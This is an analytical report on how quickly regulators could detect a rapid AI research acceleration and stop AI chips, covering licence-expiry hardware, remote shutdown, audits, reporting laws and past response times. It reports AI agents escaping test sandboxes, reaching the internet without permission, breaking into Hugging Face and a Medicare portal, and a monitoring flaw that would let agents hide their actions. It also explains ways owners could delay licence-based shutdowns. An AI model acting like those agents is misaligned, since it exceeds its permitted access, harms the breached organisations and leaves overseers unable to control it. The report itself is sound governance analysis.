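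Petrie's paper doesn't set a fixed licence length. Its calculation of how likely the random numbers are to repeat assumes two licences per block per day. If chips used up each licence before loading the next, refusing new licences would stop them after 6 hours on average and 12 at most. But the paper recommends licences that are valid for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work while engineers restore the connection. If the failure lasted longer, people could send licences by satellite or carry them to the site on a storage device.

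An authority could combine frequent renewal with long validity, but frequent renewal would then do little to shorten the delay. Suppose each block may hold up to three days' allowance, and the chip tops it up every 12 hours. The chip then always has between two and a half and three days left. Renewing every hour would push the average even closer to three days. The average delay is half a period only when chips run down to zero before they renew. With regular top-ups, the delay is close to the maximum allowance, so adding a day's allowance to protect against network failure also lets the chip run for an extra day after a refusal.

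The authority would have to enforce that maximum, because the blocks add each new allowance to what they already hold. It would know how much it had granted. Each licence is tied to a particular random number, so an owner can't stockpile licences for future requests. But unless the authority kept count, an owner could still build up a large allowance by requesting licences more often than the work required.

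The blocks count operations, so an idle chip keeps its allowance even when switched on. After a refusal, an owner could set some chips aside and use them weeks later. This would not increase the total work the chips could do, but there would be no date by which every chip had to stop. A developer in the middle of a rapid acceleration would probably use the chips immediately, because early improvements would speed up later work.

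Licences can also expire on a set date. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, allows for either method. An expiry date would set a firm deadline, but a disconnected chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

Cutting the power could greatly shorten the delay for chips with the embedded blocks. When these chips restart, they generate new random numbers that no earlier licence fits, so a one-minute power cut after a refusal would leave a data centre's chips without permission to run. An authority that could interrupt the power would therefore not have to wait for the licences to run out. Chips that use the firmware licence can load a stored licence after a restart and continue.

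The same feature would be a nuisance for law-abiding operators, because after an ordinary power failure thousands of blocks on every chip would need new licences before work could resume. Petrie also acknowledges that sending out the random numbers, about 10 kilobytes, may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected to protect secrets.

Some of Petrie's alternative blocks would use monthly licences, because they rely on a limited store of secret bits instead of cryptography. Mixing them with other blocks should not lengthen the delay much, because each block controls something the chip needs, and the chip would stop working properly once enough of the short licences expired. No chip on sale contains these blocks, and manufacturers would need years to put them into a large share of the world's AI chips.

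### Slowing chips to 1%

In a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, a chip keeps 1% of its performance after its licence expires. The slowdown starts when the licence expires, so the delay is the same as for a complete halt.

O'Gara and colleagues treat what a chip does when its license expires as a separate design choice. The chip could lose all its capabilities or only one, such as fast transfers to memory. A partial limit might make licensing easier for owners to accept, because they could still save their work or investigate a fault after a mistaken refusal.

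Slowing chips to 1% of normal performance, instead of stopping them, would still leave some research running. Over a year, it would allow the equivalent of 3.65 days of work by the whole data centre at full speed. That is slightly more than the 3.4 days that staggered 6.8-day licences would allow before they expired. With six-month licences, most of the work after a refusal would happen before expiry, so the remaining 1% would matter much less. An authority that uses very short licences would therefore have more reason to insist on a complete halt.

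### Orders to switch off

An authority that doesn't want to wait can try remote disablement. This is easiest when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider can suspend the account or reduce the number of chips available to it. CNAS (2025) cites the ability to shut off access at any stage as a reason to rent computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips, which the seller can't control after the sale.

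The order must reach every provider the developer uses. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others or move to a country with looser rules. Suspending one account might take minutes, but finding and suspending all of them could take much longer.

In the opening case the developer owns its data centre, so the order would go to the company the authority wants to stop. A cooperative company could cancel the jobs on its chips within minutes and shut down the machines in an orderly way within hours. An uncooperative company could go to court, claim to have complied, or ignore the order. The authority would then have to send people to the site.

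Another option is to ask the electricity supplier to disconnect the data centre. Large data centres usually have batteries and generators, so the chips might not stop until the fuel ran out. A site with its own power station would not depend on the supplier. Disconnection would also stop everything else in the building, including work unrelated to AI research.

Electricity meters are more useful for checking whether a site has shut down than for identifying what it is running. According to Ansari, power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. But when everything at the site is supposed to be off, any large demand for power would show that something was still running.

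None of these routes would stop a chip whose location the authority doesn't know. Petrie chose a dead man's switch for the embedded design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach hidden chips that are shielded and offline. Those chips would instead stop when their licences expire, so the authority wouldn't have to find them.

Licences that expire would give the authority less power than a remote switch, which may make them more acceptable. CNAS stresses that offline licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down at will, and it does not advocate such an ability. Owners would know in advance how long their chips could run, which is valuable to a business but also means an authority can't use the licence alone to stop chips immediately.

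Location checks could have a similar effect. Ansari mentions a proposal by Brass and Aarne for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify where it was. Disconnecting the chip would then cause a shutdown instead of preventing one. The delay would depend on the interval between checks and any extra time allowed for network failures, so the designer would face the same trade-off as with a licence that lasts for days.

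### Firmware updates and revoked keys

A manufacturer might also try to stop chips by issuing new firmware, but someone has to install it. Petrie's 2024 plan relies on owners to load the licensing firmware and make their chips reject older versions. Governments could require this by law or make it a condition of buying more chips. Those pressures might work over several months in ordinary times, but they would be much weaker against an owner who knew the next update would switch the chips off.

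Revoking a cryptographic key has a similar weakness. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a security component that checks the firmware before the GPU starts and supports key revocation. A startup check does not affect a chip that is already running. A disconnected chip also cannot receive notice that a key has been revoked, whereas a licence expires without any message.

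The two methods work better together. CNAS (2024) had earlier proposed a security module that blocks a chip unless it has up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. An owner could then refuse an update only until the existing licence ran out, so firmware changes would also be delayed by at most one licence period.

It is uncertain how fast any of this would be in practice. Petrie's papers describe designs but contain no trial on a working fleet, and Ansari rates each method's feasibility but not its speed. Without observed times for firmware updates, key revocations or remote shutdowns across a large AI fleet, it would be unwise to assume that any of them would take only hours.

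### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, the company whose chips matter most, opposes remote switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, states that Nvidia GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia does not object to optional software that the customer controls.

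This is a strong argument against a secret command that can stop any GPU at any moment, since anyone who stole that power could do enormous damage. It applies less well to an offline licence that accepts no incoming stop command and whose terms the owner knows. The restraint also doesn't need to cover scanners or games consoles. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

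Even so, licences would not remove the danger. Petrie acknowledges that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, and that faults in the security blocks could interrupt legitimate work. Short licences would give operators less time to fix either problem before their chips stopped. CNAS also regards the Clipper Chip as a bad design, but it cites the security module in Apple's iPhones as evidence that hardware controls can protect their users. The disagreement is partly about whether a mandatory restraint could ever be as trustworthy as a feature customers want.

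Nvidia has also denied that a switch already exists, saying that no feature in its GPUs lets the company or a remote actor disable them (Wccftech, citing Reuters). This statement about current products doesn't mean that Nvidia would be unable to build a restraint. In 2021 it limited the cryptocurrency-mining performance of some of its chips. Petrie thinks a licence lock would probably be simpler, since it wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work a chip was doing.

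Nvidia does offer tracking, through software now called Fleet Intelligence. It began as an optional service that customers installed themselves, and Nvidia presented it as a way to monitor power use, errors and how busy each GPU was. According to Nvidia's introduction to the tool, the finished product also raises alerts and runs cryptographic checks on the GPUs' integrity. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

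The tool only monitors chips, but it could help an authority check whether a cooperative operator had shut down its chips, because GPU activity would drop. If an operator disconnected its machines, the reports would stop and the chips could keep running.

US law may eventually go further. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could comply with the location requirements of the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

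Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences for advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. How quickly this could shut down a chip would depend on how often the chip repeated the check. If it checked only when it connected, a refusal would not stop a chip that was already running.

### Shutdown times compared

The table below gives the time from the authority's decision until the chips halt, assuming the restraint works and the chips are in constant use. The licence figures are calculated from Petrie's designs, using example values for the number of spare licences and the maximum allowance. The figures for remote orders are rough estimates. None of the times comes from an observed shutdown of a large AI fleet, although cloud providers routinely suspend accounts.

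| Method | Best case | Typical case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence of 10^15 cycles, no spares | Almost immediate | 3.4 days | 6.8 days | Design, calculated at 1.7 GHz |
| The same licence with one spare | 6.8 days | 10.2 days | 13.6 days | Design, calculated at 1.7 GHz |
| Firmware licence, 100 one-time bits over five years | Almost immediate | 9 days | 18 days | Design, assumes no restarts or spares |
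| Firmware licence, 10 one-time bits over five years | Almost immediate | 3 months | 6 months | Design, assumes no restarts or spares |
| Embedded blocks, two licences a day, used up before renewal | Almost immediate | 6 hours | 12 hours | Design, calculated |
| Embedded blocks, three-day allowance topped up every 12 hours | 2.5 days | 2.75 days | 3 days | Design, example values |
| RAND's licence | Depends on licence period | Half the period | The full period, without spares | Design; chips continue at 1% |
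| Suspension of cloud accounts | Minutes | Hours | No stop if the developer owns its chips | Estimate; method in routine use |
| Shutdown by the data centre's operator | Minutes | Hours | No stop if the operator refuses | Estimate |
| Power cut by the electricity supplier | Minutes | Hours to days, with backup generators | No stop if the site has its own supply | Estimate |

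## How often would audits and reports reveal an acceleration?

An authority can't withdraw permission until it has evidence that something has changed. If that evidence comes from audits, the time taken to detect a change depends mostly on the interval between audits.

Suppose auditors come every T weeks and an acceleration is equally likely to start at any time between two visits. The wait for the next visit is then T/2 on average and T at most. With annual audits, the wait averages 26 weeks and can reach 52. With quarterly audits, it averages 6.5 weeks and can reach 13.

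Those figures assume that the next audit always finds the acceleration. One that began three days before a visit would leave almost no trace in the company's data. If the change takes m weeks to stand out from ordinary variation, the average wait becomes m + T/2. Auditors may also overlook a change that is large enough to see. If each audit has an independent chance p of catching it, the average wait, ignoring m, is

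T × (1/p − 1/2)

If each annual audit had a 50% chance of detecting the acceleration, auditors would take an average of 78 weeks to find it. They would then still have to write their report.

### What the laws require

Of the three US states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. They must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it.

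The audit covers AI used only inside the company, but in a limited way. Each developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. Rapid progress is not on the list, so a company could follow its framework exactly while its software improved at eight times the usual pace, and the auditor would have no duty to mention it.

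The act also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If automated researchers built an equally capable model with half the computation, the act might not cover it.

Quarterly reporting comes closer to what a licensing authority would need. New York, California and Illinois all require large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the summaries are due every three months, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's SB 53 allows three months or another reasonable timeframe, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois also lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule. In all three states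 the company decides what to assess, and none requires the summaries to cover how fast research is moving.

Incident reports are due much sooner. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. For an imminent threat, it allows 24 hours, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, and an acceleration may not count as one.

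The Illinois act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

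A smooth acceleration, in which the models did what their developer wanted, would fit none of these. California, New York and Illinois all want incident reports to state whether internal use was involved, but that helps only after something has gone wrong.

The Chip Security Act would add even less, because its periodic on-site audits would only check where exported chips are. A developer with 100,000 chips would pass an audit if they were all in the right building.

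| Rule | Timing | Does it cover AI used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Yearly from 2028, with a summary up to 30 days after the report | Yes, but only compliance with the company's risk framework |
| Internal-use risk summaries in California, New York and Illinois | Every three months; California and Illinois allow another reasonable schedule | Yes, but the company chooses what to assess |
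| Incident reports in Illinois and New York | 72 hours | Yes, if a listed incident occurs |
| Incident reports in California | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Yes, if a listed incident occurs |
| Incident reports under the EU code | 2 to 15 days | Uncertain, because EU duties centre on models placed on the market |
| On-site audits under the Chip Security Act | Periodic | No, they concern the chips |

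Chan and colleagues similarly find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators a company must report.

### Why chip meters may show nothing unusual

Meters in the chips would give a licensing authority a source of information that today's regulators lack. They could report far more often than an auditor visits, but they would not measure software progress.

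In the opening case, the developer runs 100,000 chips at full capacity both before and after the acceleration. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the chips achieve twice as much with the same number of operations and about the same power. The acceleration changes what the research produces and how much computation each result needs, which meters don't measure.

Finer measurements might show a change in the type of work the chips are doing. The counters on Nvidia's H100 also track memory use and traffic between chips, according to Ansari. Large training runs need much more traffic between chips than automated researchers that each use a few chips. A sudden fall in traffic across the data centre could therefore mean that the developer had moved chips from training to automated research, or that it had more customers to serve.

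Workload classifiers are meant to recognise such patterns automatically. Ansari describes some that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data on power, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were. Nobody has systematically tested how they perform when an operator disguises its work, and accuracy falls when a developer splits training between several cloud providers.

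Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms in a wide search. If an authority scanned 1,000 computing clusters, ten of which were training AI, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time in either direction would flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 of the others. That might be good enough for finding undeclared AI training, since inspectors could follow up about 60 cases. It would help little in the opening case, where everyone already knows that the data centre does AI research, because the classifier would correctly label the work as AI both before and after the acceleration.

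### Signs of automated research

The more useful evidence is inside the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Several of these could reveal an acceleration well before an annual audit would.

The most direct metric is algorithmic efficiency, measured on a set of tests. The proposal compares one year with the next, which is too slow to catch a rapid acceleration, but a company could repeat the tests every week. How soon weekly tests would reveal one depends on how precise they were.

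At today's pace, efficiency grows about 3.5% a week. If the pace rises to k times that, efficiency after t weeks will exceed the old trend by a factor of about

e^(0.035 × (k − 1) × t)

Suppose the company can measure efficiency only to within 25%. If efficiency grew at eight times the trend rate, it would exceed the trend by that margin in a little under a week, while at twice the trend rate it would take more than six weeks. So if someone were measuring, the fastest and most dangerous accelerations would show up soonest.

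Weekly measurement could be expensive, because good estimates may require a company to train extra models that it has no other use for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by focusing on improvements made after the main training run. This suits the first weeks of an acceleration, when most gains would probably come from enhancing existing models. Efficiency can also improve because a company has scaled up its training, rather than because its AI has become better at research, though scaling up is a less likely explanation if the company's stock of chips is fixed.

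Companies would find it easier to report how they divide their computation among different uses, which they already track because they have to plan months ahead and control costs. A shift towards running AI for internal research, especially relative to running it for customers, could be a sign of automation. This metric would have shown the hundredfold rise in the share of research computation that OpenAI used to run AI for internal coding. But it is commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments.

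A third kind of evidence is how researchers spend their time. Software could record how much of the day staff spend writing code and designing experiments, and how much they spend directing AI systems and reviewing their output, though staff might object to the monitoring. If the share spent directing and reviewing AI rose quickly, AI would probably be taking over the research. A company could also ask its researchers how much faster they expect progress to be over the next six months. Unlike the time records, their answers would be forecasts, though subjective ones.

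Money is a slower guide. The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computation:

capital share = computation costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

The ratio of a company's spending on compute to its spending on staff should rise as AI replaces paid staff. It would also rise if the company started a larger training run or chip prices went up, so auditors would need other evidence to confirm an acceleration.

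Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics on their list register automation only after it has happened, and that the metrics can mislead just when they matter most. For example, AI might do 95% of the research while progress still has to wait for people to choose the research direction. If AI then learned to do that too, the measured level of automation would rise by only a few points, but the pace of progress could rise dramatically.

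### Anthropic's index

Anthropic already publishes a measure of this kind, the index that reached 26% in August 2026. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the index gives the share of research that the company's Claude models "lead", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. On the same scale, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

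The index gave a public sign of rapid change more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due, but it was still slow compared with an acceleration that takes only weeks. Anthropic published the August figure in mid-September, so outsiders would have learned of a change that began on 1 August more than six weeks after it started.

Anthropic also measured itself, using its own models to make the ratings. A new model might classify the same task differently from its predecessor, which would make the trend harder to interpret. Because the index is made up of shares, it can't exceed 100%, so it would hardly change once Claude led nearly everything, however fast the research went.

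OpenAI has released comparable data on staff productivity, the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a level at which these measurements would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy contains a related threshold, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year. This is only a doubling of the pace, and the calculation above suggests that confirming it would take weeks even with frequent measurements.

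An authority would also have to trust the numbers. A company that expected to lose its licences would have a strong reason to understate automation, and it would control most of the data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that independent organisations check the results or collect the data themselves. Outsiders would find it hard to do either quickly.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside an AI company could see the data as it comes in. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear whether any have started work.

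Regulators in other industries already do something similar. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They suggest that outsiders could also evaluate an AI company's new systems before its staff begin to use them. Such a check would not depend on a fixed schedule, but it would miss improvements that didn't involve a new system.

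If an embedded evaluator reviewed efficiency data every week, the average wait for a review would be half a week. With a measurement error of 25%, the change would also take time to stand out, so the evaluator would detect an eightfold pace after a total of about a week and a half, and a doubled pace after about seven weeks. Reviewing the data every day would save only three days in either case, and more precise measurements would help more.

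Data alone may not be enough, because staff at these companies are losing track of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An evaluator who relied on interviews might hear only what an AI system had told the staff.

Bodkin and colleagues want embedded auditors to test for this. In their proposed comprehension audit, the auditors follow development as it happens and select a significant piece of work, such as a change to a training method. The people responsible must then explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but they don't have to explain the inner workings of a model better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can show they understand it. Repeated failures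 would suspend the whole unit's right to release its work.

I think audits of whether people still understand the research would be a useful addition to efficiency data, but a poor substitute for it. A failed audit would show that people no longer understood the research, which is likely in a fast acceleration but could also happen in a badly run project. A team might also pass during an acceleration because it understood the few pieces of work the auditors chose, and those pieces would make up a smaller part of the total as AI produced more.

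Embedded evaluators would also need the right to report outside the company. Otherwise, they could detect an acceleration without the authority knowing it had a decision to make. The September commitments were voluntary, so a company could in principle restrict access when outsiders most needed it.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases how often it inspects on how long a violator would need to make the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates that time for each kind of material, then uses the estimate to set a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

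| Material | Time to convert it into weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspection intervals only loosely match the time a state would need to make a weapon, since a state with plutonium metal could finish well before the one-month goal. But inspections do become more frequent the closer the material is to being usable in a weapon. An annual visit is acceptable for low-enriched uranium because a violator would still have months of work to do.

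The same principle applied to AI would start from the time an accelerating developer needs to make an unacceptable gain. The authority also has to decide and the chips have to stop within that time, so

longest safe audit cycle = time to the unacceptable gain − time for the change to show − decision time − longest shutdown time

Suppose an authority will not accept more than a threefold gain in software efficiency. At eight times today's pace, that gain takes four weeks. The acceleration takes about a week to show, the authority takes a week to decide, and the chips' licences, with no spares, take up to 6.8 days to expire. That leaves about a week, so someone would have to check the data weekly. At twice today's pace, the threefold gain takes 16 weeks and the acceleration takes more than six weeks to show, which leaves about seven weeks between checks. A three-month reporting schedule would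 be too slow in both cases. With the 60-day licences of the opening case, no audit cycle would be short enough at the eightfold pace, because the licences alone could outlast the four weeks.

A regulator could also adjust how often it inspects, as the IAEA does. Yearly audits might be enough while people still did most of the research, followed by monthly and then weekly checks as AI took over the work. The schedule would have to rely on the metrics described above, which tend to lag.

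Ansari argues that no chip will resist every attack, so governance hardware should aim for the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence. But that evidence is useful only once someone checks for it, so this approach also depends on frequent audits.

The quantity is the hardest part of the IAEA's approach to copy for AI. The IAEA uses about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and physicists can estimate how long it would take to make one. No comparable figure exists for AI, and the threefold limit in the example is invented. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet participants doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One objected that making such a line more concrete also makes it less closely related to the danger of an intelligence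 explosion.

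## How quickly have companies and governments acted?

Once an authority has evidence of an acceleration, someone still has to decide to stop the chips. Nobody has faced that decision, so the best available evidence is how quickly companies and governments have acted on other AI problems. In 2026, OpenAI stopped work within a day of recognising each of two security incidents, but it took eight days to recognise one of them. It told a government about a third incident twelve weeks after it happened. The US Commerce Department put a new export rule into effect three days after announcing it. A bill to require tracking of exported chips has been before Congress for about 19 months without becoming law.

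### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks when they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.
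- 5 July: after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It had rebuilt the damaged system by 8 July and resumed testing.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- 19 July: a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its own agents to the breach, and it said so publicly the next day.

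OpenAI therefore began to stop the runs eight days after the breach started. Detection took almost all of that time, because OpenAI decided to stop them on the same day as the alert.

The delay is longer if measured from the first warning signs, which some staff saw in late May, more than seven weeks before the alert. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They dealt with a damaged system and let the tests resume, and agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. Those seven weeks could count as detection time or decision time, depending on whether a company "has evidence" when one team sees something or only when its leaders do, but the response latency is the same either way.

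Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and made it public within five days. A software-driven acceleration inside a company would have no outside victim to report it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that immediately after the incident, the company paused frontier-model work in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 28 July, according to an update from OpenAI (2026), it had deactivated and encrypted the pre-release research model involved. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

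The August announcement came 38 days after the breach began, but OpenAI had already acted by stopping the first runs a month earlier. The breach was also only one reason for the August measures. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of its standards.

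### A same-day pause in September

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started on the day of the incident.

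Between the two incidents, OpenAI introduced a stricter monitoring procedure. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The whole process should take about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

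It is unclear whether this procedure led to the September pause. The procedure does show that a company can make most of a decision in advance and leave staff only a short time to object. But its trigger is a suspected security violation, so very fast research progress would not set it off.

The procedure also depends on monitoring that is hard to evade. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

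The September pause is the closest recorded case to the operator shutdown in the earlier estimates, which put a cooperative shutdown at minutes to hours. It supports those estimates only roughly, because OpenAI stopped certain kinds of work rather than the chips themselves, and could have used the chips for other work.

Outsiders knew less than the company at every stage. Press reports of the pause had appeared by 25 September, five days after it began. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. An authority that relied on public announcements would have believed for three weeks that the most capable models were idle. OpenAI also decided when it was safe to restart, whereas under a licensing regime the authority would make that decision.

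### Incidents that surfaced months later

An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government Medicare portal for health data, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The agent reportedly gained access on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on when in August it found out.

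For an outside authority, those 10 to 40 days would be part of detection time. The incident-reporting laws in Illinois and New York would allow only 72 hours for a report, but they cover a narrow range of incidents.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest breach therefore went undisclosed for at least three months. OpenAI has found many smaller cases while reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

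| Case (2026) | Event | Company's discovery | First known decision | Outsiders informed | Days from event to informing outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; source confirmed 20 July | 19 July, began stopping test runs | 21 July | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, told the government | 10 September | 84 |
| OpenAI research model | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September, paused training | By 25 September | Up to 5 |
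| Anthropic's tests | From April | Date uncertain | Date uncertain | 30 July | At least 91 for the earliest |

In these cases, most of the delay was in noticing or reporting the problem. Once the right people understood it, they quickly decided to stop. But the companies had strong reasons to stop, because a model that breaks into other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A software-driven acceleration would instead bring the developer better products and a lead over its rivals, so its managers might want to continue. I expect a company would take longer to stop such an acceleration than to stop a break-in.

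### Governments using powers they already have

US law lets the Commerce Department block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The quickest method is a letter to a single company. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia told its investors five days later.

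Within a week of the letter, the government gave Nvidia temporary permission to continue developing the H100 and to handle orders through its Hong Kong site. On 7 October, six weeks after the letter, it issued a public rule with similar limits for the whole industry. The government can therefore issue an immediate order before it has worked out the exceptions and details. The dates don't show how long officials had discussed the letter before sending it.

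On Monday 16 November 2026, the department announced a public rule requiring exporters to get licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considered likely routes for diversion to China, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect that Thursday. The public has 60 days to comment, but only after the rule is in force, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

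The last step took only three days, but officials had worked on the proposal for at least three and a half months before the announcement, because Nvidia was already commenting on it in July.

The same rule allowed more time for chips already in use. Overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms now need a licence, but CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* notes that those already serving such firms have 90 days from the effective date to get one. They can continue without one until 17 February 2027, 93 days after the announcement. An order to stop an AI developer's chips would also interrupt work in progress, so officials might feel similar pressure to allow a grace period.

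Officials can use existing powers without a vote in Congress, but they can still disagree. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. President Trump said the dispute was between officials who wanted to be friendly with China and officials who wanted "a blowup". He also told reporters it would be unwise to insult China just before visiting.

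Export powers also have limited reach. The November licence requirement exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, if exporters meet certain reporting rules. If the developer in the opening case were an American company with a data centre in the United States, neither the letter nor the rule would apply to its chips. The proposed "kill switch" bill would give the Department of Homeland Security power over such a developer.

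Even the power over rented chips may be open to legal challenge. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres. The November rule already regulates some of this use. If the department lacks clear authority to do so without the bill, a company affected by the rule might have grounds to sue.

### Passing a new law

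Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version ten months later, in March 2026. By 11 November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the measure, but the administration had not endorsed it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the measure to the final package, Eastland reports.

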